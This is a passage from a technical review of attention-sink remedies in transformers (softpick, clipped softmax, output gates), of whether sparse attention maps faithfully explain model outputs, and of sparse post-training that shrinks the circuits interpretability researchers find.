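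Leaving the negative-scoring tokens out of the denominator as well does not work, as Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026) show in *Underscoring the Problem*. If every score in a row is negative, the denominator is zero. Scores in an untrained model are as likely to be negative as positive, so such rows are common near the start of a text, and Sood and colleagues found them in all 12 layers of a new model. Other rows have scores only barely above zero, so the formula divides by a tiny number and the gradients explode. In a model with 130 million parameters, the gradients exceeded 10¹² in size and the loss never fell below the level of random guessing.

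Softpick trains from scratch with its full denominator and fails only in the modified versions, so the paper's subtitle, "Why Softpick Fails at Initialization", is misleading. Sood and colleagues also gradually removed the negative terms from a trained 340-million-parameter model. Training stayed stable until about a fifth of the terms' contribution remained, then broke down. With a ninth remaining, the model could still retrieve facts, but 61 of its 384 heads were dead. A row of zeros passes no gradient back to its scores, so nothing in that row can revive it. A score below the entmax threshold has a similar problem.

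One variant that did work keeps the full denominator when computing the weights but ignores the negative terms when computing gradients. At 230 million parameters, it found a passkey in all texts of about 1,024 tokens, while softpick found it in none of them. Softpick had succeeded in 99.8 per cent of cases at 130 million parameters, but Sood and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and size, so its failure at the larger size could be an effect of scale or an unlucky run.

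### Clipping the finished weights

Clipped softmax, from Bondarenko and colleagues, leaves the softmax formula in place and trims its result. It stretches the weights so that they range from slightly below 0 to 1 or slightly above, and then cuts off whatever lies outside 0 and 1. If the lower end is −0.03 and the upper end 1, a softmax weight p becomes

w = max(0, 1.03p − 0.03)

Clipping sets any weight below about 0.029 to exactly zero. In the row with 0.9 on a sink and the rest spread over 99 tokens, the sink keeps 0.897 and the other tokens get zero. Clipped weights pass no gradient, so training stops pushing the scores further apart, and the extreme values that hinder quantisation stop growing.

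Clipping thus gives a head an easier way to use its sink, but doesn't necessarily remove the sink. It can also set every weight in a row to zero, but only if the row is long and its scores are nearly equal. In a row of 100 tokens with equal scores, every weight falls below the cut-off, while in a row of ten, each token keeps a weight of 0.073. Because clipping comes after softmax, the result for the ten tokens is the same whether they all score −3 or 3.

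The formulas give very different row sums for the same scores:

| Row sum | 10 tokens scoring −3 | 10 tokens scoring 3 | 1,000 tokens scoring −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax-plus-one | 0.33 | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Learned term, c = 2 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Sigmoid with bias | 0.05 | 6.7 | 0.05 |
| ReLU divided by length | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Softpick | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clipped softmax | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |

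### A gate behind the map

One can also leave the attention weights alone and turn down the head's output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply it by a gate between 0 and 1:

gated output = sigmoid(x · W) × output

Here x is the vector of the reading token and W is learned. The gate can be a single number for the whole head or a separate number for each entry of its output. Bondarenko and colleagues tried gating in 2023 to remove extreme values from smaller models. Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested it in a much larger mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. After 400 billion training tokens, the main variants compared as follows.

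| Gate | Weight on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.467 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| For each entry of the output | 0.048 | 94 | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.073 | 98 | 5.792 |
| For each entry, shared by all heads | 0.301 | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.297 | 125 | 5.820 |
| For each entry, never below 0.5 | 0.451 | 892 | 5.900 |
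| For each entry, the same for every token | 0.364 | 471 | 5.917 |

The best gate removed about nine tenths of the weight on the first token and lowered perplexity by 4.4 per cent. Extra parameters don't explain the improvement, because adding the same number through more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and a single gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters. The gain was smaller in an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130. Gating also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model diverged without the gate but trained well with it.

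Much of the gain has little to do with sinks. A gate that can't go below 0.5 leaves the sink almost intact and still achieves nearly half of the improvement. A gate on the value vectors achieves more than three quarters of it while the first token keeps 0.297 of the attention weight. Qiu and colleagues offer another explanation. In an ordinary head, only a weighted average separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so together they can do no more than a single matrix of limited rank. A gate between them makes the combination more expressive, even if the attention map doesn't change.

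To remove the sink, a gate must be able to get close to zero separately for each head and each reading token. The value gate depends on the token being read, so it can't be set separately for each reading token. It also removes nearly all massive activations but leaves much of the sink, which weakens the case that massive activations cause sinks.

The gate appears to serve the purpose that Barbero and colleagues attribute to sinks. In the gated model, the average size of the entries in the heads' outputs is 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, about as small as in the model without gates. Heads in both models thus add little most of the time, but gated heads do this by closing the gate instead of attending to a sink.

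Qiu and colleagues released their trained models, and Alibaba adopted the gate in the softmax layers of Qwen3-Next later in 2025. Motif 3 also has an output gate.

### Two kinds of sink

Allowing a head to attend to nothing replaces only the attention sinks that serve the same purpose. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) distinguishes these from "broadcast" sinks, which have a value vector of normal length. When every token attends to a broadcast sink, the head adds roughly the same vector to all of them. Both kinds of sink appear as a vertical stripe in the attention map, so telling them apart requires examining the value vectors.

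Fesser and colleagues first trained a single head on an artificial task in which it had to leave some tokens unchanged and modify others. The head learned to put 99.3 per cent of its attention weight on a sink for tokens it had to leave unchanged, and 1.2 per cent for tokens it had to modify. The sink's contribution had a length of 0.063, against 7.9 for an ordinary token. Setting the sink's value vector to zero did not change the error, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error from 0.019 to 0.500. The attention weights were the same in both tests, which shows that the head depended on the sink contributing almost nothing.

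They then found both kinds of sink in trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Emptying a do-nothing sink hardly changed the model's final vectors, while emptying a broadcast sink changed them substantially. But replacing the broadcast vector with one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value vector. Much of what these heads broadcast is therefore the same for every image.

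When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with the output gate of Qiu and colleagues, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The gated model had many more sinks overall and classified slightly more images correctly (61.0 per cent against 60.2). Adding registers, which are spare tokens that developers give image models to absorb artefacts, moved both kinds of sink onto the registers without removing them.

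Fesser and colleagues gave broadcasting its own route by adding a summary vector, which each layer computes from all patches and returns directly to them. They also added a training penalty on attention heads that send the same vector everywhere. Combined with the gate, these changes cut broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image, with accuracy at 60.6 per cent. Without the gate, they cut sinks further, to 0.04, but accuracy fell to 54.9 per cent, so a model with fewer sinks is not necessarily better.

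In vision transformers, unlike in language models, every patch can attend to every other, so the rise in broadcast sinks may not carry over to language models. But the main measurements by Qiu and colleagues track only the weight on the first token, so they would miss a new sink elsewhere in the text.

Fesser and colleagues didn't test the other remedies, but the formulas suggest which kind of sink each can replace. The extra term in softmax-plus-one or gpt-oss acts as a token with no value vector, so it can replace a do-nothing sink but can't broadcast anything. The learned first token of Xiao and colleagues has a value vector, so it could replace both kinds. Sigmoid attention, ReLU attention and softpick allow all the weights in a row to be at or near zero, but they don't prevent every token from attending to the same broadcasting token.

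### Where the off switch appears in the map

An extra term in the denominator also acts as a gate. Ye and colleagues show that softmax-plus-one equals the ordinary softmax row multiplied by Z/(1 + Z), where Z is the sum of the exponentials in the row. In gpt-oss the factor is Z/(exp(c) + Z). In both, the scores determine the factor, which appears in the map as the row sum. Qiu and colleagues' output gate depends instead on the reading token's vector and is applied after the map, so every row of the map still sums to one.

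The second version of differential attention lies between these designs. Its rows sum to 1 − λ, with a separate λ for each token and head. When the two maps in a head are identical, the factor 1 − λ is equivalent to a gate with one number per head. When they differ, λ also changes the relative weights of the tokens. Ye and colleagues do not report how much this reduces sinks.

Attention weights in a row always sum to 1 under softmax, but when a head can attend to nothing, the sum varies and is informative. Under softmax-plus-one, a row sum of 0.33 means that the head's output is about a third of what softmax would give for the same scores. Row sums can be misleading to compare, because the sum also rises with the number of tokens, and a row with both positive and negative weights can have a small sum even if its individual weights are large.

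An output gate makes the map less informative about how much a head contributes. Suppose a row in an ordinary model has 100 tokens, with 0.90 of the weight on an empty sink, 0.05 on a relevant token and 0.05 spread over the other 98. A gated head could produce the same output without the sink:

| | Sink | Relevant token | Other 98 tokens | Gate | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | none | 1.9 |
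| Gated head | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 20 |

The gated map gives the relevant token ten times as much weight, but after the gate its contribution is 0.05 in both cases. With one gate per head, a reader can correct the map by multiplying each row by its gate. With a separate gate for each entry of the output, no single number can correct a row, because the gate may let through one part of a token's value vector and block another. A nearly closed gate also shrinks the gradients that reach the attention weights, so training does little to make them meaningful. The map of such a head may show a clear pattern that has almost no effect on the model.

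A lighter first column also isn't evidence of sharper attention. In both rows, the relevant token has only as much weight as the other 98 tokens combined. Removing the sink improves the map only if the model also learns scores that separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones more clearly.

Qiu and colleagues come closest to testing this, though they don't measure the weight on relevant tokens. In the last layer, their gated model attended more strongly to individual tokens than the ordinary one. On RULER, the long-text tasks also used to test entmax, the two models scored nearly the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5) after training on texts of that length. If the sink had been drawing attention away from relevant tokens, removing it should have helped more. The gap was large only after the researchers stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At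 that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suspect that the ordinary model's sinks don't adapt well to the altered encoding, in which case the gate helps by giving heads a more robust way to turn off, not by sharpening the attention map.

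## Do sharper maps point at the inputs that matter?

An attention map faithfully explains a model's output to the extent that the words with the most weight are the ones that influenced the output. Researchers usually test this by estimating each word's importance in another way, such as deleting the word and measuring how much the output changes, or computing the output's gradient with respect to the word's vector. If the map is faithful, its weights should rank the words in roughly the same order as these estimates do.

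*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants to rank inputs by importance should use attention, when gradient and deletion methods already produce such a ranking. Attention maps are appealing because the model already computes them and multiplies its vectors by the weights they show. A map is therefore an accurate record of one step in the calculation, but that step may not reveal much about the input words.

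### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested softmax attention in models simpler than a transformer. A recurrent network (an LSTM) reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model uses the result to predict, for example, whether a film review is positive. Each text therefore has only one row of attention weights.

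They compared the weights with gradients and deletion using Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of words in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. Across the datasets, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion. On the IMDb film reviews, the correlation with gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about two thirds of the pairs. On nearly all the datasets, gradients and deletion agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

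The correlations with gradients were much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers the correlations because it mixes information between words before attention is applied. The vector at "waste" in "what a waste of time" also holds information about the neighbouring words, so a large weight on that vector isn't necessarily a large weight on the word.

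Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but when they moved the weight to "was", the prediction stayed the same. Sharp rows were only slightly harder to replace in this way, even though they single out a few words. In every dataset, some texts had a large weight on one word, yet the model gave almost the same output with a very different row.

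Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. A trained part of the model normally computes these weights, but Jain and Wallace bypassed it and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one number, the prediction. Finding another set of weights that gives the same prediction is therefore unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

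They proposed several tests of their own. The first forces the weights to be equal. If the model does just as well, it didn't need attention, and there is little point in reading its map. Another passes the LSTM's weights to a simple network that sees each word on its own. If the weights mark important words, they should help this network too. The last trains an "adversary", a whole model that must copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

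| | IMDb | SST | 20 Newsgroups | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.902 | 0.831 | 0.942 | 0.775 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.879 | 0.822 | 0.934 | 0.706 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | – | 0.404 |
| Simple network, LSTM's weights | 0.905 | 0.824 | – | 0.753 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.700 | 0.592 | – | 0.503 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network on every dataset tested, and helped it more than weights it learned itself. The adversarial models matched the original predictions with different attention maps, though the maps differed less than those of Jain and Wallace. The adversarial models' weights were useless to the simple network on every dataset except one on anaemia, where they worked as well as the LSTM's.

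So the weights do carry information about which words matter, but other weights would have led to the same prediction. The debate is unlikely to end soon, according to *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey. Jain and Wallace themselves saw promise in sparse attention. They reasoned that if an attention layer selects a few inputs and drops the rest, the selected inputs are responsible for the output by construction.

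### Sparse attention over mixed vectors

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested that idea on three of the same datasets. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative (IMDb and SST) and posts as being about baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups). One model was an LSTM and the other a transformer with two layers of one head each. As in the earlier work, an attention layer combined the network's output vectors into one. Its weights were computed with softmax, sparsemax, or sparsegen, a version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity.

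Sparsegen's setting is a number λ below 1 (unrelated to the λ of differential attention). In its simplest form, sparsegen divides the scores by 1 − λ and then applies sparsemax, so a higher λ gives a sharper row. At λ = −3, the scores of "loudly" (2, 1.5 and 0.1) become weights of 0.53, 0.41 and 0.06. At λ = 0, which is plain sparsemax, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and at λ = 0.5 they are 1, 0 and 0.

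Meister and colleagues first checked how far each internal vector depends on a single word. They took the gradient of each vector's length with respect to every word and computed the entropy of these gradients, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). For the softmax LSTM on IMDb, the entropy was 0.71, which in a 179-word review is equivalent to influence split evenly over about 40 words. The lowest value for any model and dataset was 0.46. A zero in the map therefore removes one internal vector, but the word at that position can still affect the output through many others.

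They then compared the attention weights with the importance of the words and with the importance of the internal vectors. These are the average correlations with gradients:

| | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
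| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In nearly every case, sparsemax made the attention map a better guide to which internal vectors matter. For the LSTM, the attention weights match the vectors' importance almost perfectly. This is largely because the vectors reach the output only through the attention layer, so a vector with zero weight has zero importance.

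The results for words are mixed. The correlation with gradients fell in four of six cases and rose in two, while the correlation with deletion fell in three and rose in three. The average over all twelve comparisons was 0.35 with softmax and 0.34 with sparsemax. Meister and colleagues put more emphasis on a separate IMDb experiment, in which the correlation fell as they raised λ. They conclude that sparsity may make attention even less plausible as a way of understanding a model.

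### Does sparsity spread information out?

Meister and colleagues suggest that a model responds to sparse attention by spreading information over more internal vectors. They draw on an experiment similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary. Accuracy on IMDb was 0.76 when they moved a trained LSTM's attention elsewhere without retraining the rest of the model, and 0.90 when they trained a new model to attend elsewhere. The new model had presumably learned to store the necessary information at the positions it could attend to.

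The experiment shows that information can move if training forces attention away from its usual place, but not that sparsity has this effect. The paper's measurements weakly suggest the opposite. Under sparsemax, the influence on each internal vector was concentrated in fewer words in five of six comparisons. For the transformer on SST, for example, the entropy of this influence fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between texts.

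Meister and colleagues seem to have misread a second piece of evidence. They computed the entropy of the words' importance for the final prediction, which is low if only a few words matter. Its correlation with λ was negative for both models on all three datasets, between −0.41 and −0.94. They conclude that entropy rises as attention gets sparser. But by their own definition, a larger λ means more sparsity, so a negative correlation means that entropy falls. Unless the sign in the table is a misprint, sparser attention went with predictions that depended on fewer words, as its advocates would hope. The effect may be small, since the entropy was high at every setting.

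The falling correlation on IMDb has a problem too. Meister and colleagues used a version of Kendall's τ that lowers the score when one ranking has ties and the other doesn't. All the words with zero weight are tied, while their gradients almost always differ. If k of n words have positive weights and the rest are tied at zero, even a map that ranks the words as well as it can scores no higher than

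√(1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / (n(n − 1)))

For a review of 179 words, the limit is 0.69 with 50 positive weights, 0.33 with ten and 0.18 with three. A softmax map has no such limit because its weights are almost never equal. Raising λ therefore lowers the correlation even if the map still highlights the right words. This doesn't happen with the internal vectors, because those with zero weight also have zero importance and are tied in both rankings. The published figures don't show how much of the decline comes from the ties.

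A better comparison would be to delete the ten words with the most weight under each function and see which deletion changes the output more. Jain and Wallace acknowledged a related weakness in their study: disagreement about the order of many irrelevant words could hide agreement about the few that matter.

The choice of datasets also makes it hard to find a benefit. Wiegreffe and Pinter had dropped 20 Newsgroups from their later tests because equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones, and they considered SST borderline. If a model hardly needs attention, training does little to shift weight onto the right words, whether or not the attention function is sparse.

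Meister and colleagues give good reason not to assume that sparse attention is easier to interpret, but their evidence that it is harder is weak. They also mention an opposing result. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats explanation as a form of communication and, by that measure, finds sparse attention more useful for explaining a model's decisions. The two studies used different measures, so both results could hold. A short list of words might convey a decision well even if its ranking matches gradients poorly.

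### From one attention layer to hundreds of heads

These results come from tiny models with a single row of weights per text. A language model with 672 maps mixes words again in every layer, which should make any one map a worse guide to the original words. Sparse attention in every layer, as in the entmax language models, could limit that mixing. Meister and colleagues studied sparsity only in the final step, where the vectors are combined. But the limit may be loose, because if every token reads from ten others in each of three layers, up to 1,000 tokens can still affect the result.

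The newer methods would also need a different test. Under differential attention, a weight of −0.3 can matter as much as one of 0.3, so the test would have to rank tokens by absolute value. With an output gate, a large weight counts for little if the head's gate is nearly closed. Selective attention complicates deletion. In the program where "x=3" masks "x=1", deleting "x=3" removes that value and also makes "x=1" visible again, but the attention weight on "x=3" reflects only the removal.

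Kong et al., Leviathan et al., and Qiu et al. examined their maps in other ways, such as looking at hand-picked sentences, pruning tokens, or measuring the weight on the first token. Their results therefore don't show whether the weights in these models match the importance of the words any better than softmax weights do.

### Maps over images

Images seem to offer an easier check, because people have outlined the objects in many of them. In a vision transformer, whose tokens are patches of the image, the outlines show whether the attention weight falls on a horse or on the grass behind it. Most studies instead use the patches' vectors to label every part of the image, a task called segmentation, and compare the labels with the human outlines. The usual score is the area where the two agree divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes and given as a percentage.

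Attention maps in vision transformers often contain artefacts. Darcet and colleagues (2023) connected these with patches whose vectors are unusually large, and proposed registers to absorb them. Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, argues that registers treat a symptom. On this view, training a model to recognise the whole image encourages it to spread information about the main object into patches where it doesn't belong. Registers give that information somewhere else to go, while sparse attention should make it harder to spread.

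Su replaced softmax with 1.5-entmax in every layer of a small vision transformer and trained it for 200 passes through ImageNet, a large photo dataset. A simple classifier then labeled image regions using the transformer's final patch vectors.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Pascal VOC | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 69.50 | 42.80 | 19.85 | 36.79 |
| Softmax, four registers | 70.03 | 44.34 | 19.52 | 36.00 |
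| Softmax, summary token processed separately | 70.04 | 46.22 | 20.51 | 36.45 |
| 1.5-entmax | 70.06 | 48.78 | 21.97 | 37.87 |

The last three columns are segmentation scores on different sets of images. Entmax has the best score on all three, and registers help on only one. Su tested one model size and did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the one-point gain on Cityscapes could be chance. The six-point gain on Pascal VOC is more convincing. Depth estimates hardly changed, although they also depend on the patches.

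One of Su's measurements shows that a layer can be better at locating an object but less useful. Su checked how often the patch most similar to the model's summary token, which represents the whole image, lay inside the box around the object. This happened more often in the early layers than in the late ones, yet the early layers were much worse for segmentation, presumably because their vectors held less information about what the object was.

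### Changing the attention of a finished model

Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of sparsity more cleanly in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* by changing a model without retraining it. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Zohra and colleagues replaced softmax with entmax in the last layer of the image network, using α = 1.2, which is much closer to softmax than Su's 1.5. They then labeled each patch with the class name whose text vector was most similar to the patch's own.

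CLIP's standard attention compares queries with keys. Earlier researchers had found that segmentation improves if the last layer instead compares queries with queries or values with values, so that each patch attends to patches like itself. The gain from entmax varied with which of these comparisons was used. The table shows scores on Pascal VOC for two sizes of CLIP.

| | Smaller model, softmax | Smaller model, entmax | Larger model, softmax | Larger model, entmax |
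|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with keys | 13.4 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| Queries with queries | 33.2 | 42.6 | 6.1 | 17.5 |
| Values with values | 45.3 | 42.5 | 24.6 | 30.9 |

Entmax improved segmentation in every case but one. The exception was the smaller model when it compared values with values, where attention was already concentrated on the right object. Zohra and colleagues conclude that sparsity helps in proportion to how much weight the original map puts outside the object. To check this, they added up the weight from an object's patches to other patches of the same class. Entmax raised this total in every case except the one where segmentation got worse. This is the most direct evidence in the image studies that sharpening moved weight onto the right patches.

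They also compared entmax with two other changes to standard attention. At a lower image resolution, the smaller model scored 13.4 on Pascal VOC with softmax and 21.8 with entmax. Randomly dropping as many patches as entmax does left the score at 13.4, so it matters which patches get zero weight. Halving the softmax temperature raised the score to 19.4. This achieved more than two thirds of entmax's gain without giving any patch zero weight. Zohra and colleagues report only that one temperature, and another might have come closer to entmax's score.

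They print the effective number of attended patches above their example maps and describe it as sharply lower with entmax, but they don't give a dataset average. Su doesn't report the effective number at all. So we can't say how much sharpening it took to gain a given number of points.

Segmentation scores can also change a great deal without any change in the attention map. Each transformer layer adds its attention output to the vector that came in. When Zohra and colleagues left out that incoming vector in the last layer, the smaller model's score with standard softmax attention rose from 13.4 to 30.4. The attention weights stayed the same, because the layer computes them before this addition. The incoming vector had obscured what attention contributed. A segmentation score therefore measures the patch vectors, which attention only partly determines.

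### Differential attention in CLIP

Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *DiffCLIP*, trained CLIP models from scratch with differential attention in both the image and text networks, using either 2.3 million or 7.9 million image-caption pairs. With the larger set, accuracy at recognising ImageNet classes without further training rose from 31.8 to 33.8 per cent. Accuracy on a test of fine visual details, such as which way an object faces, rose from 21.9 to 27.6 per cent. Other gains were smaller. After training a simple classifier on each of nine classification datasets, average accuracy rose from 77.0 to 77.3 per cent, but accuracy fell on three of the datasets.

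Hammoud and Ghanem attribute the gains to less attention noise, but they report neither segmentation scores nor measurements of the maps. Their evidence is the maps for two images, each with two search words. For "mug" and "lamp", for instance, ordinary CLIP highlights parts of the background, while DiffCLIP highlights the named object more clearly.

CLIP's image network never receives the search word, so its attention map for a given image is the same for "mug" as for "lamp". The highlighted areas in these pictures must also depend on how well parts of the image match the text, but the paper doesn't describe how. A clearer picture could come from better patch vectors as easily as from a cleaner attention map.

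### Plausible is not the same as faithful

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that much of the dispute over attention comes from confusing the two. Showing that a different map would have led to the same prediction is a problem only if the original map is meant to be the one true account of the model. If it is only meant to offer a reasonable justification, researchers should test it by asking people.

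Comparing a map with a human outline of the object measures plausibility, which is how right the map looks to people. Suppose a model recognises boats mainly by the water around them, so covering the water would change its answer but covering the boat would barely affect it. A faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly against an outline of the boat. A method that moved weight from the water to the boat would raise the score but make the map less faithful, unless the model had also come to rely on the boat.

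The opposite mistake is also possible. If Su is right that information about the object spreads into the background, a head that attends to a patch of sky may be reading information about the boat from it. The map looks wrong to a viewer, who sees what was originally in the patch rather than what its vector contains by the last layer. Jain and Wallace encountered the same difficulty with recurrent networks.

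Tests that plant a fact in a language model's input are less prone to this problem. A model can't predict a random seven-digit number from the surrounding text the way it can predict "boat" from the water, so if it answers correctly, it must have used the number in its input. Attention weight on the number is therefore weight on something the model needed, although the head with the most weight there may not be the one that supplied the answer.

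Even a faithful attention map may not help people. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks on which attention weights agree well with the importance of the inputs, and tested whether the maps increased people's trust in the model and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention doesn't work as an explanation even on these tasks.

None of the three image studies reports testing faithfulness by covering patches. Such a test would cover the patches with the most weight and compare the drop in the model's confidence in its answer with the drop from covering the same number of patches at random. Running it on the same model with softmax and with entmax would show whether the patches weighted most in the sharper map have a larger effect on the model's confidence.

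## Does sparser attention make a model's circuits easier to find?

Interpretability can also mean tracing an output back to the parts of the network that produced it. A circuit is a small set of heads, other components and connections that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on one task. Circuits are hard to find in an ordinary language model, partly because softmax lets every head pass some information from every earlier token. Draye, Lei and colleagues (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, 2025) removed more than 99 per cent of these connections from two already trained models and found much smaller circuits.

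One well-known circuit continues repeated text. In an example from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), a text contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage" again. An induction head attends from the second "vintage" to "cars" and predicts "cars" as the next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, explains that the induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "cars" records that "vintage" came before it. The induction head uses this record to find "cars". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives causal evidence that these heads matter in small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence in larger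 models.

### Two ways to trace an output

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail. The first might be "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", which should continue with a number from 64 to 99. The second has 1301 in place of 1363. Researchers run the first prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output on the second. If this lowers the probability of 64 to 99 relative to lower numbers, the head was carrying information about the starting year.

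They repeat this for every head, rank the heads by the size of the drop, keep the top ones and fix the outputs of the rest at zero or at their average. The circuit is the smallest set of heads that preserves, say, 90 per cent of the preference. The same procedure works for individual connections between tokens within a head.

Ranking heads one at a time can mislead when several heads can do the same job. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) lists seven kinds of head that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, the test with Mary and John. One kind, the backup head, can take over when the main heads that copy the name are disabled. Patching a main head may therefore have little effect, even if that head normally copies the name.

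An attribution graph gives a more detailed picture of a single prompt. Researchers first train a substitute for the feedforward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, which builds their output from a small number of active features. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as words for size. The graph's nodes are the features active on the prompt, and its arrows show how much one feature directly raises or lowers another. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed. Leaving normalisation aside, the effect of one feature on another through a single head is then a product:

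effect = activation of the first feature × attention weight × match

The match is a number for how well the head's matrices turn the first feature into something the second responds to. With an activation of 4, a weight of 0.5 and a match of 0.3, the effect is 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Each arrow is the sum of these effects over all the heads, so it doesn't show which heads mattered, and in an ordinary model there may be dozens. A head with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum.

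### A gate on every connection

Draye and colleagues multiply each softmax weight by a gate that is either 1 or 0. The probability that it is 1 depends on the same query and key that produce the weight:

probability of an open gate = sigmoid(query · key)

This product is not divided by the square root of the vectors' length. In GPT-2 that length is 64, so the gate depends on eight times the ordinary score. The scores for "loudly" (2, 1.5 and 0.1) give two gates that are almost certainly open and a third that is open with probability 0.69. Lowering all three scores by 0.5 wouldn't change the softmax weights, but it would cut the third probability to 0.04. The row would then usually be 0.57, 0.35 and 0. The row isn't rescaled to sum to one, so a head can attend to nothing if all its gates are closed. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the start marker is mostly confined to the first three layers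 and close to zero in later layers.

Training penalizes the sum of the gate probabilities, which is the expected number of open gates. A closed gate passes on no information, whereas a penalty on ordinary softmax weights would only make them small, and small weights can still carry information. A closed gate can reopen during training because an approximate gradient treats it as adjustable, but a score below the entmax threshold gets no direct gradient.

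On its own, such a penalty could close every gate, so Draye and colleagues minimise the number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target close to the original loss. Training automatically gives more weight to prediction when the loss rises above the target, and more weight to the penalty when it falls below. They also found that training was more stable when the sparse model learned to imitate the original model's predictions.

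| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Those targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2 per cent for GPT-2 and 4 per cent for OLMo, although the abstract describes the result as no loss of performance. The sparse OLMo did nearly as well as the original on standard benchmarks.

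In a text of 64 tokens, a GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible connections, including each token's connection to itself. If the percentage refers to these, about five remain open. Most tokens would then attend to nothing in most heads. Top-k attention can't produce such a map, because it keeps at least one connection for every token.

The gate and the condition on the loss come from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), which describes a transformer that predicts how objects in a scene will move. Two billiard balls affect each other only when they are about to collide, so the connection between them should be open only then. Lei and colleagues argue that softmax weights are an unreliable guide to such links. A model can predict correctly as long as the relevant object gets some weight, even if irrelevant ones get more, so no cut-off is sure to separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones.

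### How much smaller the circuits are

Draye and colleagues looked for circuits on two tasks per model. They tested GPT-2 on the name test and the test with years, and OLMo on a longer version of the name test and a programming task that involved naming a function's argument. They counted the parts each model needed to preserve 90 per cent of its preference for the right answer. They also ran a separate test on GPT-2 with a single example of copying, and in another they counted the heads and connections behind the arrows in ten attribution graphs.

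| Test | Heads | Connections between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks | 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer | 5.4 to 97 times fewer |
| Copying a string of letters | 9 instead of 61 | – |
| Arrows in attribution graphs | 3.4 times fewer | 16.1 times fewer |

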